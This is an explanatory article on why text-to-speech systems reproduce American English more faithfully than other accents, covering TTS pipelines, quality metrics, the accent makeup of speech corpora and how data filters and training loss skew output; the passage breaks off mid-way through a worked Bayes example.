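# Accent bias in speech synthesis: why synthetic voices favour American English

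## Accents, synthetic speech and what counts as quality

Accent bias in speech synthesis is the tendency of text-to-speech (TTS) software to reproduce some accents of English more faithfully than others, usually favouring American English. TTS reads books and web pages to people who cannot see them, answers customer calls, and speaks for voice assistants. It can also imitate a particular person from a short recording, which matters to patients who are about to lose their voice. Developers make TTS software by training neural networks on recorded speech. In *Accent Vector*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) attribute the bias to the fact that large, clean, well-annotated recordings are far easier to get for American English than for other varieties.

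People who argue about the quality of synthetic speech often mean different things by a good voice. A synthetic voice can sound entirely human and still have the wrong accent.

### Accent, variety and who speaks English

An accent is a pattern of pronunciation that a group of speakers shares. Zhong, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, include intonation and rhythm in their definition as well as vowels and consonants. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, point out that everyone has an accent, so the everyday habit of treating some people as "accented" and others as neutral reflects social attitudes.

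A variety is a whole form of English, such as Scottish or Singapore English, with its own accent and often its own words and grammar. The distinction between variety and accent matters for synthesis because the input text contains the words but mostly doesn't indicate the accent. Kukanov and Chai (2026), in *Singlish, Can or Not?*, tested existing systems on Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The synthetic voices said particles such as *lah* and *lor*, which were in the text, but did not reliably reproduce the rhythm and vowels that go with them.

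Some differences between accents are easy to hear. Most Americans pronounce the r in "car", while most speakers in England drop it. Americans also tend to pronounce the t in "water" as a quick tap, close to a d, and they say "bath" with the vowel of "trap". *Quantifying Speaker Embedding Phonological Rule Interactions in Accented Speech Synthesis* (Lertpetchpun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses these contrasts to separate American from British speech. For Indian English, *Training-free L2-Accented Speech Generation* (Lertpetchpun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists "very" pronounced roughly as "wery" and "three" pronounced with a t-like sound at the start. A native Spanish speaker may say "bery" for "very" and "estones" for "stones".

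Timing is also part of an accent. In many Indian languages, successive syllables have fairly even lengths, and Indian English keeps some of that evenness, while American English shortens unstressed syllables. The same experiment tested the effect of timing by imposing American timing on a synthetic Indian English voice. An accent classifier gave the intended accent an average probability of 86.4% with American timing and 93.1% with the voice's own timing.

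Linguists call English L1 English when it is a speaker's first language and L2 English when it is learned after another language. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, counted 372 million L1 speakers in 2026, about 25% of all English speakers, and 1,121 million L2 speakers. The L2 count depends on how much English a person must know to qualify, and some criteria raise the total to two billion, which would make the L1 share smaller. L1 English also includes varieties other than British and American, such as Singapore English, which is a first language for many of its speakers.

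### How a sentence becomes a voice

CosyVoice 3, built at Alibaba by Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), is a convenient example because other developers have kept building on its design. Suppose a Londoner supplies five seconds of speech with a transcript and wants to hear that voice say "Three cars turned left by the water." This task is called zero-shot voice cloning, which means imitating a speaker from a short clip, the reference recording, without further training on that speaker.

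The software first splits the sentence into text tokens, which are words or common fragments of words. If the user typed "3 cars", it also has to convert the digit to "three" at some point. The tokens contain only spelling, which doesn't show whether the r in "cars" is pronounced.

A second component, the speech tokenizer, turns the reference recording into discrete speech tokens, 25 per second, or about 125 for this clip. It reduces each slice of audio to a short list of numbers, rounds each number to one of a few whole-number levels, and reads the rounded list as the digits of a single number, which is the token. Du and colleagues trained the tokenizer on about 530,000 hours of speech with several tasks at once, including transcription, language identification and emotion recognition, so that the tokens would capture what somebody said and something of how they said it.

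A language model, the same kind of network that underlies chatbots, then receives the transcript of the clip, the new sentence and the clip's speech tokens. It predicts the next speech token from everything before it, appends that token and repeats until it predicts an end marker. *Optimality of FSQ Tokens for Continuous Diffusion for Categorical Data* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the previous version, CosyVoice 2, where the reference text and its tokens go in first so that the continuation fits the speaker's style. If the London sentence lasts two seconds, the model has to produce about 50 tokens.

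The language model seems to be the stage that determines whether "cars" is pronounced with or without its r. Kukanov and Chai fine-tuned CosyVoice 3, meaning they trained the existing model further, on a smaller dataset of Singapore English. The accent changed most when they adjusted the language model, while adjusting the next stage made no difference they could hear. They listened to only five validation clips, so this is only a useful hint.

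The decoder then turns tokens into sound in two stages. It first produces a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band over time. CosyVoice 3 uses flow matching for this. The decoder starts from random noise, x. A network estimates the direction v that leads from the noise towards plausible speech, and the decoder takes a small step that way, replacing x with x + v·Δt, and repeats. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses ten such steps. The estimate depends on the speech tokens, the reference clip's spectrogram and a speaker embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the voice. The last two supply much of the timbre, the quality other than accent that distinguishes one speaker from another. A second network, called a vocoder, then converts the spectrogram into an audio waveform.

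*Voxtral TTS* (2026) and *Phoenix TTS* (2026) also predict speech tokens from text and a voice sample, and *TTSonic* (2026) initialises its decoder with weights from CosyVoice 3. In contrast, F5-TTS, a widely used open model, has no language model and converts text to a spectrogram by flow matching alone.

Older systems chose pronunciations explicitly. A front end looked up each word in a pronunciation dictionary, or applied spelling rules if the word had no entry, and produced a string of phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. An American dictionary lists an r in "car" that a southern English one omits, so developers built a separate front end for each accent. Some current models still take phonemes as input, and Du and colleagues concede that systems working from raw text give people less control over pronunciation. But the dictionary never fully determined how a voice sounded. *Modelling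 low-resource accents without accent-specific TTS frontend* (2023) reports a voice trained for Irish English using a British front end. The voice pronounced r's after vowels, as Irish speakers do, although the phoneme string left them out.

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts spoken audio to text, the reverse of speech synthesis. A network trained on recordings paired with transcripts takes in audio and outputs the words it computes to be most probable. It has to map different pronunciations to one spelling, such as "car" with and without the r pronounced, and how well it does this for a given accent depends on what the training recordings contained. Developers of synthetic voices use ASR to transcribe the large amounts of audio on which they train new voices. Du and colleagues, for example, ran several recognisers over web recordings and kept the transcripts on which the recognisers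 differed by less than 15% on average. Researchers also use ASR to score the finished voice.

### Four kinds of quality

Naturalness is how much speech sounds as if a person produced it, whatever the accent. Researchers ask listeners to rate clips from 1 to 5 and report the average, called the mean opinion score (MOS). In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), Huang, Sanders and Cooper had 25 listeners rate real and synthetic speech in ten English accents, and told them to consider pronunciation, prosody and noise when judging naturalness. The wording of these instructions differs between studies. Michel and colleagues use a version of MOS that averages nine attributes, some about naturalness and some about how easy the speech is to understand, so two scores of 4.2 from different papers may not measure the same thing.

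Listening tests cost money, and many papers instead use UTMOS, a neural network that predicts the naturalness rating listeners would give. It works better for comparing systems than for judging single clips. Huang and colleagues found that UTMOS scores correlated with their listeners' naturalness ratings at 0.96 when averaged over each system, and at 0.65 for individual clips.

Intelligibility is whether a listener can make out the words. The usual measure is word error rate (WER). Usually a speech recogniser, rather than a person, transcribes the clip, and a program compares the transcript with the correct text.

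WER = (substituted + dropped + inserted words) / (words in the correct text)

The London sentence has seven words. If the recogniser returns "tree cars turned left just by water", it has substituted "tree" for "three", inserted "just" and dropped "the". Three errors in seven words give a WER of 43%. A perfect transcript scores 0%, and a very bad one can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. The "tree" error is likely with an Indian English speaker, even one whom everyone in the room understood, which is one reason to interpret WER with care.

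Speaker similarity is whether the clip sounds like the same person as the reference recording. Listeners can rate that from 1 to 5 as well. The automatic version feeds both clips to a network trained to tell speakers apart, takes the vector of numbers that it computes for each, and reports the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Two genuine recordings of the same person score below 1. They averaged 0.71 in Kukanov and Chai's data, so a clone's score means little without such a baseline.

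Accent fidelity, the last of the four, is how closely the speech matches the intended accent. Huang and colleagues asked listeners whether two clips had the same accent, regardless of whether they sounded like the same person. The automatic score is again a cosine, between vectors from a network trained to tell accents apart. Some researchers instead report the probability that such a network assigns to the intended accent. The choice of listeners matters more here than for the other three. Zhong and colleagues recruited raters from the speaker's own region, who also marked the parts of words where the accent slipped.

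Listeners find it hard to rate speaker and accent separately. In Huang and colleagues' test, the two ratings correlated at 0.75 across individual clips. Ratings for naturalness and accent correlated at only 0.26, so a high naturalness score gives little information about whether the accent is right.

The four scores diverge in one of Kukanov and Chai's results. They gave Chatterbox, an open voice-cloning model, clips from 50 Singapore speakers and compared its output with the speakers' real recordings. Both similarity rows below measure closeness to the reference clip.

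| Measure | Real recordings | Chatterbox clones |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (UTMOS, higher is better) | 2.50 | 3.34 |
| Intelligibility (WER, lower is better) | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| Speaker similarity (cosine) | 0.708 | 0.724 |
| Accent similarity (cosine) | 0.628 | 0.589 |

The clones scored better than the real speakers on the first three measures and worse on the fourth, accent. Their WER was lower even though the recogniser's developer had tuned it to Singlish. The accent gap is small in absolute terms, no Singaporean listeners checked it, and CosyVoice 3, which scored 0.637, did not show it on this measure. Human ratings show a similar but less clear pattern. Huang and colleagues' listeners, 19 of whom were American, rated Chatterbox above the real recordings for naturalness (4.23 against 4.05), though some of those recordings have audible flaws. They rated it below the recordings for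 accent (4.09 against 4.68) and speaker similarity (4.33 against 4.76).

"Worse quality for Singapore English" could therefore mean any of four things, and according to the automatic scores, only one applies to these clones. An engineer who tried to make the clones sound more natural would be trying to raise a naturalness score that is already higher than the real speakers'.

Listeners who don't know a speaker may not notice when a synthetic copy of the voice loses the speaker's accent. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people judging unfamiliar voices from standard test sets may be unable to tell the best synthetic speech from a recording. In another finding they cite, people who listened to clones of their own voice told the real recordings from the synthetic ones with 87% accuracy, relying mainly on accent and prosody.

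## Which kinds of English the speech datasets contain

Much of the English in public speech datasets comes from volunteers who read books aloud for LibriVox, a project that publishes free audiobooks of texts whose copyright has expired. *ICASSP 2021 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020) reports that LibriVox had over 10,000 books, most of them in English, and 11,350 readers. The project accepts anyone who volunteers, so its mix of accents depends on who comes forward, and most of those who read in English seem to have been American.

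### Why audiobooks became the standard source

To train a voice, a developer needs recordings, the exact words in them and permission to use both. LibriVox readers work from texts that Project Gutenberg, a free online library, already holds in digital form, so the words come with the audio. *LibriTTS* (Zen, Dang and colleagues, 2019) lists the other corpora (collections of recordings) that synthesis researchers had. ARCTIC worked well for older methods, but its seven hours of speech are too little for a neural network. Another corpus had 300 hours of audiobooks read by a professional, but its licence ruled out commercial use. LibriSpeech, which other researchers had compiled from LibriVox to train speech recognisers, had 982 hours from 2,484 readers. Companies could use it freely, and synthesis researchers began to use it too.

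LibriSpeech was poorly suited to training synthetic voices. Some background noise in the training data does little harm to a speech recogniser, which has to output "water" whether or not a fan is running, but a synthetic voice learns to reproduce the noise along with the speech. LibriSpeech also stores only 16,000 samples of sound per second. A recording can't hold frequencies above half its sampling rate, in this case 8,000 Hz, and part of the hiss of an "s" is higher than that. The compilers had also cut the speech at silences longer than 0.3 seconds, which breaks up the melody of a sentence, and removed the punctuation that a model could use to learn where to pause.

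Zen and colleagues built LibriTTS from the original LibriVox files, with 585 hours of speech at 24,000 samples per second. They trained the same model on the cleaner parts of each corpus and had listeners rate synthetic versions of six readers' voices. All six scored higher with LibriTTS, by 0.09 to 0.36 points on the five-point scale, although it supplied only about half as many hours.

Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences recorded by volunteers around the world on their own devices, has far more accents than the audiobook corpus LibriTTS but much worse sound. *GLOBE* (Wang, Song and Jha, 2024) measured the effect on synthetic speech by training the same voice-cloning model separately on several corpora. Trained on LibriTTS, the model produced speech with a predicted naturalness score (UTMOS) of 3.88 and a word error rate of 6.2%, compared with 2.86 and 10.6% when trained on Common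 Voice. Developers who wanted a voice to sound good therefore had good reason to choose the audiobooks, which meant training on American speech.

Wang, Song and Jha created GLOBE by heavily filtering Common Voice to get both varied accents and clean sound. Their model scored 3.85 and 6.3% with GLOBE, close to its scores with LibriTTS.

### What the main corpora contain

| Corpus | Hours | Speakers | Accents | Accent labels | Recording |
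|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LJSpeech | 25 | 1 | One reader | None | Volunteer audiobooks, 22.05 kHz |
| LibriTTS-R | 585 | 2,456 | Mostly American | None | Volunteer audiobooks with sound restored by software, 24 kHz |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech, English part | About 45,000 | – | Mixed, shares unknown | None | Volunteer audiobooks of uneven quality |
| VCTK | 44 | 109 | 11 | For each speaker | Studio, 48 kHz |
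| L2-ARCTIC | Under 50 | 24 | 6 L2 accents | First language, with some mispronunciations marked by hand | 44.1 kHz |
| AccentDB, recorded part | 9 | 8 | 4 Indian accents | For each speaker | Soundproof booth |
| Common Voice 14, English part | 3,347 | 88,904 | 337 labels | Self-reported, missing for half the speakers | Volunteers' own devices, often noisy |
| GLOBE | 535 | 23,519 | 164 | Self-reported, with gaps filled by a classifier | Filtered Common Voice, 24 kHz |

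The audiobook corpora, including the largest one, come with the least information about accents. The *README.txt* for a set of LibriSpeech training scripts describes the accents as "various and not marked", with a US majority. *TokAN* (2026), a paper on changing the accent of recorded speech, describes LibriTTS-R as mainly American too, and the English part of Emilia, a newer large-scale corpus, as diverse in accent. None of these descriptions includes a percentage.

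Lyth and King (2024), in *Natural language guidance of high-fidelity text-to-speech with synthetic annotations*, came closest to measuring the accents in the audiobooks. They used a language-identification network to convert clips from three smaller corpora, with 53 known accents in all, into vectors. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the accent from the vector, and it reached 86% accuracy on held-out clips. They ran it over the 45,000 hours of Multilingual LibriSpeech and over LibriTTS-R, and spot-checked the results, but they don't report how many hours each accent received. The text-to-speech model they trained on these labels produced the requested accent in only 68% of cases, as measured by the same classifier. They suspect this was due to noisy labels and a "very imbalanced distribution of accents" in the training data.

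The shares were not published, and the small ones would be unreliable anyway. Suppose that 90% of the 45,000 hours were American, and that the classifier mislabelled 14% of those hours, spreading them evenly over the other 52 accents. Each accent would gain about 109 hours of American speech. An accent with 50 genuine hours would then appear to have about 150, more than two thirds of them American. In practice, the classifier would confuse similar accents more often, so Canadian English would gain more than 109 hours and Vietnamese English less.

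A large corpus can also contain many accents but little speech in each. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that VoxPopuli includes English in 15 European accents, but this accented speech makes up 29 of its 1,800 transcribed hours.

The corpora with reliable labels are small because somebody has to find the speakers, record them and check the result. For *AccentDB*, for example, Ahamad, Anand and Bhargava (2020) recorded volunteers with strong Bangla, Malayalam, Odia or Telugu accents in English in a soundproof booth. Each volunteer read at least 250 sentences three times, and the researchers cut out sneezes and giggles by hand. This produced nine hours and six minutes of speech from eight people. The researchers generated the dataset's American, Australian, British, Welsh and "metropolitan Indian" speech with Amazon Polly, a commercial TTS service,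 so anyone who uses AccentDB as a standard for those five accents is relying on synthetic speech.

In L2-ARCTIC, two men and two women for each of six first languages (Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese) read sentences from the older ARCTIC corpus, according to *Analyzing the Impact of Accent on English Speech* (Premananth, Kugathasan and Espy-Wilson, 2025). Annotators marked the sounds that speakers substituted, dropped or added in some of the recordings. The corpus is excellent for studying an accent, but four people can't represent everyone who speaks English with a Hindi accent. Newer collections for neglected accents are often meant for testing speech recognisers, and their range of speakers is also limited. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a dataset with 57 participants, about three quarters of them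 from one ethnic group, the Brahmin/Chhetri.

### Hours and speakers in Common Voice

Common Voice is the only large corpus with published figures for hours of speech by accent. In *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS*, Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2025) counted the English clips in version 20 whose speakers had stated an accent. The last column below divides each accent's hours by its number of speakers.

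| Stated accent | Hours | Speakers | Average per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 432.5 | 5,218 | 5 minutes |
| England | 133.8 | 1,507 | 5 minutes |
| India | 130.7 | 1,254 | 6 minutes |
| Germany | 95.9 | 3 | 32 hours |
| Canada | 90.4 | 635 | 9 minutes |
| Australia | 67.5 | 540 | 8 minutes |
| Africa | 33.4 | 178 | 11 minutes |
| Ireland | 23.8 | 123 | 12 minutes |
| Scotland | 23.0 | 109 | 13 minutes |
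| Philippines | 7.7 | 83 | 6 minutes |
| Malaysia | 2.2 | 60 | 2 minutes |

The US accounts for 42% of these 1,041 hours, India for 13%, and the whole of Africa, which has a single label, for 3%. Malaysia has 0.2%. Metzger and colleagues cite two earlier audits, of versions 7 and 13, which also found that US English was by far the most common accent. The imbalance is milder than in the audiobooks, but it persists even though the project invites contributions from everywhere. These figures cover only the labelled speech, and the unlabelled part could be quite different.

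The datasets contain more hours of German-accented English than of Canadian or Australian English, but all 95.9 hours come from three people. A model trained on them would have no way to separate the features of the accent from the timbre of those three voices. The Malaysian recordings come from sixty people, which is enough to show what their speech has in common, but each person contributed about two minutes.

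The AccentDB recordings show how easily a classifier can confuse an accent with the voices of the people who speak it. Ahamad and colleagues trained one to tell the four Indian accents apart, and it was right 99% of the time on new clips from the speakers it had trained on. In another test, the classifier had to choose between only two accents, but it was trained on one speaker of each and tested on a different speaker. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 96%, depending on the accents and the training speakers.

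One safeguard is to limit how much any one person contributes. *AccentCL* (Tseng, Quamer and colleagues, 2026) allows 50 clips per speaker when training an accent classifier, and *Beyond Controllability* (2026) allows 150. With a limit of 50, the three German speakers would supply at most 150 clips, or about twelve minutes at roughly five seconds a clip, instead of 95.9 hours. The smaller figure is a fairer measure of how much variety their recordings contain.

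A dataset with many speakers can also be poorly suited to training a synthetic voice. The Speech Accent Archive, which linguists often use, has recordings of over 2,100 people with about 200 accents, all reading the same paragraph. The recordings total about 16.5 hours, or 28 seconds per person. Because everyone reads the same words, the archive is very good for comparing accents, but it would be very little help in training a synthetic voice to say words outside the paragraph.

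### How a recording gets its accent label

All these counts depend on correct accent labels. Common Voice asks its volunteers to describe their own accents. This costs nothing, and people usually know where they are from, but their descriptions don't always match what a listener would hear. Ahamad and colleagues give the example of a native Bangla speaker who enters "Bangla" after losing most of that accent over many years in Britain. Li Xinyuan and colleagues worry about the reverse case, in which people who speak English as a second language describe their accent as American or southern English. Some answers are unusable, such as "not bad" and "A'lo", which Wang and colleagues found when they cleaned the labels for GLOBE.

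The accent categories are imprecise even when speakers answer honestly. Tseng and colleagues note that labels tend to follow national borders, although a speaker from the American South and one from the Northeast may differ more than an American and a Canadian do. Speakers from Lagos and Nairobi would both count as "African" in the table above.

About half the speakers in Common Voice left some of their details blank. To fill in the missing accents for GLOBE, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the speakers who had given one. They first merged or dropped any accent with fewer than five speakers or ten clips, then drew extra examples from the rare accents so that the common ones would not dominate the training. The classifier reached 97% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers for each label, and they used it to label the remaining speakers.

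That figure applies to people who had volunteered a label, and those who hadn't may be harder to place. Other classifiers do much worse on clips from mixed sources. Tseng and colleagues tested three on clips from several corpora, asking only which of five broad regions, such as North America or South Asia, each speaker came from. CommonAccent, which was trained on Common Voice, was right for 56.0% of clips, the more recent Voxlect for 64.8%, and the team's own AccentCL for 76.0%. The first two were at some disadvantage because an answer outside the five regions counted as an error.

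Li Xinyuan and colleagues tried a method that needs no accent labels for training. They took a network that other researchers had trained on radio broadcasts to predict where on Earth a clip was recorded, and ran it on every clip in Common Voice. They drew a rectangle on the map for each accent. If the predicted point fell inside the Indian rectangle, they treated the clip as Indian English. They could build a dataset from the predicted locations alone, or keep a clip only if its predicted location agreed with the speaker's own label.

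The second method made large cuts. The table below shows some of them and the precision of the location network on a separate test set. Precision is the share of clips placed in a region whose speakers had reported that region's accent. The last column shows the precision of GenAID, an ordinary accent classifier, on the same test set.

| Stated accent | Hours before | Hours after | Share kept | Precision, location network | Precision, GenAID |
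|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 130.7 | 113.1 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Canada | 90.4 | 64.8 | 72% | 9% | 21% |
| US | 432.5 | 222.7 | 51% | 78% | 89% |
| Africa | 33.4 | 10.9 | 33% | 95% | 74% |
| Scotland | 23.0 | 1.5 | 7% | 17% | 77% |
| Ireland | 23.8 | 0.8 | 3% | 3% | 62% |

The network probably rarely recognises an Irish accent. That is far more likely than 97% of the Irish speech in Common Voice being mislabelled, which would mean that nearly everyone who claimed an Irish accent was mistaken or joking. When the network did place a clip in Ireland, the speaker had claimed to be Irish only 3% of the time. Its results for Scotland are not much better, and Li Xinyuan and colleagues say that it is weaker on the British Isles. They trace its performance to which radio stations happened to be in its training data. Some of the lost hours must be labelling errors, but we can't tell how many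 from these numbers.

The filter's removal of half the self-described American speech is hard to interpret for another reason. When the researchers used location alone, the network placed 701 hours of Common Voice in Canada and 512 in the US, but only about 13% of the supposedly Canadian speech came from people who had said they were Canadian. Much of the rest was probably American. The filter may have removed some L2 speakers who had overstated how American they sounded, but it must also have removed many Americans whom the network had placed in Canada.

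For India the method looks sound, since the network's labels mostly match the speakers' own and precision is high. When the network labels speech as African it is nearly always right, but it misses two thirds of the speech that people labelled African. A developer who filtered all accents this way would get cleaner labels for some but be left with almost no Irish or Scottish speech. The number of Irish speakers fell from 123 to 17, and of German speakers from three to one.

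### What the other filters remove

Few developers filter recordings by location, but nearly all who work with found recordings use other automatic filters, mainly to discard clips with the wrong transcript, poor sound or the wrong language. Each of these filters can unintentionally remove accented speech.

LibriSpeech deliberately separates out readers with more American accents. Its compilers trained a recogniser on American speakers reading from the *Wall Street Journal* and ran it on recordings of all the audiobook readers. They put the readers with low error rates into sets labelled "clean" and the rest into sets labelled "other". The dataset's Hugging Face page, *librispeech asr*, gives the aim as better recording quality and "accents closer to US English". LibriTTS and LibriTTS-R have the same readers and the same division. A developer who trains only on the clean sets to get better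 sound, as Zen and colleagues did in their own tests, is therefore also selecting for American accents, which the label "clean" does not indicate.

The transcript check in LibriTTS then removed a larger share of sentences from the "other" group than from the "clean" group. Zen and colleagues used a speech recogniser to align each sentence with the text of the book and discarded the sentence if any word failed to match. This removed 78,058 of 262,107 sentences (30%) from the larger clean set and 125,806 of 332,816 (38%) from the "other" set. The "other" readers also have noisier recordings, so accent explains only part of the difference, and the size of that part is unknown.

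Developers who collect speech from the web usually have no book to compare with, so they check one transcript against another. *Motion-Omni* (2026), which describes a system that talks and gestures, keeps a recording only if the existing transcript and a new one from OpenAI's Whisper recogniser differ by 5% or less. Under that rule, one wrong word removes any sentence shorter than twenty words. If Whisper transcribed "Three" as "tree" in "Three cars turned left by the water", the transcripts would differ by one word in seven, or 14%, and the clip would be removed. GLOBE's rule, which allows one differing word, would keep it.

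A strict rule turns a moderate difference in error rates into a large difference in what survives. Metzger and colleagues tested 16 recognisers and found average gaps between a standard accent and the worst-served one of 9 to 26 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The smallest gap was between southern British and Irish English. Suppose the recogniser gets 3% of words wrong for one accent and 12% for another, and that errors fall independently. A ten-word sentence survives only if all ten words are right:

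standard accent: 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

other accent: 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.28

The filter would keep about three quarters of the speech in one accent and about a quarter in the other. The difference would be smaller with real errors, which come in clusters because a speaker who is hard to recognise tends to be so throughout. The filter would keep very little of the Nepali recordings under any assumption, since large recognisers get about 38% of the words in them wrong.

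Ghorbani and Hansen (2023), in *Advanced accent/dialect identification and accentedness assessment with multi-embedding models*, give more direct evidence that recognition errors increase with accent strength. They trained a recogniser on American speech only and compared its error rate for L2 speakers with listeners' ratings of how strong each speaker's accent was. The correlation had a strength of 0.78, high enough for them to propose the error rate as a measure of accent. However, they had deliberately chosen a type of recogniser that is sensitive to pronunciation because it makes little use of context to guess words. Whisper learned from far more varied speech and would probably give a weaker correlation.

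The damage a transcript filter does also depends on how strict it is. *Can we use Common Voice to train a Multi-Speaker TTS system?* (2022) dropped clips only when more than 40% of the characters were wrong. That removed less than 1.5% of a set already filtered for sound quality, so it can't have changed the mix of accents much. Strict filtering may not even produce a better voice. *Raon-OpenTTS* (2026) ranked clips by transcript errors, sound quality and proportion of speech, then compared removing the worst 15% with removing the worst 50%. The lighter filter generally worked better, and the paper's explanation is that it preserved more diversity.

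Many developers screen recordings for sound quality with DNSMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording for noise and distortion. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026), a system for synthetic dialogue, requires a score of at least 2.8. Lertpetchpun and colleagues required more than 3.4 for the recordings from which their Accent Vector method learns accents. *Evaluation of preprocessing pipelines in the creation of in-the-wild TTS datasets* (2025) finds no agreed measure or threshold, and shows that DNSMOS scores lie so close together that a small change in the threshold can alter a dataset considerably. A quality filter could remove a larger share of recordings in a particular accent if its speakers tend to use cheaper microphones or record in noisier rooms, or if the network gives lower scores to pronunciations that were rare in its training data. Both explanations are plausible but have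 not been established.

GLOBE offers a partial test of whether filtering makes a corpus less varied, because Wang and colleagues measured the variety of voices before and after filtering. They removed clips with more noise than speech, with muffled sound, with more than one word different from the transcript, or with a pause longer than 930 milliseconds. That limit was the longest pause in the clean part of LibriTTS, so volunteers lost clips in which they hesitated for longer than the audiobook readers did. The filters reduced 3,347 hours to 535 and 88,904 speakers to 23,519, but the variety of voices hardly changed. On a score that works roughly like a count of distinct voices in a sample, Common Voice had 112 and GLOBE 110, compared with 95 for LibriTTS and 71 for VCTK. This is the best evidence that heavy filtering need not make a corpus less varied. However, the score is based on speaker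 vectors, which reflect timbre as well as accent, so the loss of a few rare accents might not show up in it. The number of accent labels fell from 337 to 164, partly because the researchers merged small groups and deleted nonsense labels.

Language filters provide the clearest evidence of unequal treatment. Developers who want only English speech usually use a language-identification network to remove other languages. In *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, Bafna and Wiesner (2025) tested a widely used network on English clips from Common Voice. It recognised 87.6% of clips in mainstream accents (British, American and Canadian) as English, but only about 57% of those in second-language (L2) accents when each accent counted equally, and 34.5% when each speaker counted equally. The network often mistook Filipino speakers' English for Tagalog or Cebuano, and in 83% of its errors on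 Dutch-accented English, it labelled the speech Dutch.

A filter built on this network would discard about one in eight mainstream clips and more than four in ten of the others. The MOSS-TTSD developers keep a clip only if its audio and transcript are labelled as the same language. If a network like this one labelled the audio, a Dutch speaker's good English would fail the check, because the audio would be labelled Dutch and the transcript English.

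Bafna and Wiesner trace the errors to the network's reliance on very short stretches of sound. They cut clips into pieces, in some tests only a quarter of a second long, and reversed the order of the pieces. This destroys most words, but accuracy barely fell. The network evidently relied on individual sounds, which L2 speakers carry over from another language, and made little use of the words. Adding a component that reads a phonetic transcript in sequence raised accuracy on the L2 accents in Common Voice from 57% to 82%, but lowered it by about three points on a general test of 102 languages.

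## How unequal training data shapes the accent a model produces

The imbalance in the recordings affects a model through its training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the speech in the dataset. In a system like CosyVoice 3, the loss at each step is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the speech token that actually came next. The loss is 0.1 when p is 0.9, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training gradually changes the network's parameters to lower the average loss.

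### Why errors on a rare accent cost little

Sorting the recordings by accent turns the average into a weighted sum:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

L₁ is the average loss on the first accent, and w₁ is that accent's share of the training speech. Suppose that 95% of the speech is American and 5% is Singapore English, and that the loss on each is 4. Halving the loss on Singapore English would lower the total loss by 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. Lowering the American loss from 4 to 3.89 would lower it slightly more. A change to the network that improves American speech a little and makes Singapore English much worse can therefore reduce the total loss, and training will tend to keep it.

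Unequal shares of training data affect a model's accent when the network has too little capacity or training time to fit every accent well, or when the input doesn't identify the accent. Without these limits, a network could minimise the loss for each accent separately, and the shares would make no difference. A rare accent also has few examples, which may include too few words and speakers for the model to learn the general pattern.

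Developers of multilingual systems describe a similar effect between languages. *GEPARD* (2026), which presents a speech model for live conversation, reports that two mostly English collections made up about 84% of the training mix. It attributes the model's weaker speech in other languages to this imbalance, but doesn't compare the model with one trained on a more even mix.

### When nothing indicates the accent

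If a user types "Three cars turned left by the water" and supplies no reference recording, nothing in the input shows whether to pronounce the r in "cars". Suppose that 80% of the training speech has the r and 20% drops it. If q is the probability that the model assigns to the r, its average loss at that point is:

−0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

If speakers pronounce the r in 80% of the training recordings of "cars", a well-trained model will pronounce it four times out of five, because matching that proportion minimises its training loss. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, so an American "cars" makes an American "water" much more likely later in the sentence.

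Developers usually make the output less random than this, because improbable tokens often sound like mistakes. They set a temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves a model's learned probabilities unchanged. If a model has learned an 80/20 split between two pronunciations, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities to 0.64 and 0.04. After rescaling, the model would produce the rarer pronunciation only about 6% of the time. At 0.75, the temperature that Kukanov and Chai used for Chatterbox, it would do so about 14% of the time. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of any real model.

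The closest real test, reported in *Beyond Controllability*, varied the temperature of MOSS-VoiceGenerator, a model that creates a voice from a written description. The voices became more diverse as the temperature rose from 0.5 to 2.5, as the formula would predict, but were never as diverse as real speakers. The test measured how much the voices differed from one another and did not count accents.

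The same study did measure accents requested in the written description. It requested six accents from seven open models, with 3,000 clips for each accent and model, and used a classifier to identify the accent of each clip. When asked for North American English, every model produced it in at least 74% of clips. British English had the next highest success rate in most models. Requests for Oceanian, South African and South Asian accents each succeeded less often than random guessing (one in six) in at least four of the seven models, and requests for Germanic accents did so in six. A model that always produced North American English, whatever the request, would also score well on that accent, so the high figure doesn't show that the models followed the instruction. Two of the seven are versions of Parler-TTS, an open reproduction of Lyth and King's model. Zhong, Richmond and colleagues (2024)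 note in *AccentBox* that the reproduction lacks the original's accent control.

### Why a reference recording may not be enough

In voice cloning, the reference recording is evidence of the speaker's accent. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds of one accent over another by how many times more likely the recording is under the first accent than under the second. The lower the initial odds of an accent, the stronger the evidence for it must be.

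Suppose that the training data makes the prior odds 95 to 5 in favour of American over Singapore English, and that the clip is ten times likelier under Singapore English:

Singapore : American = 5 × 10 : 95 × 1 = 50 : 95

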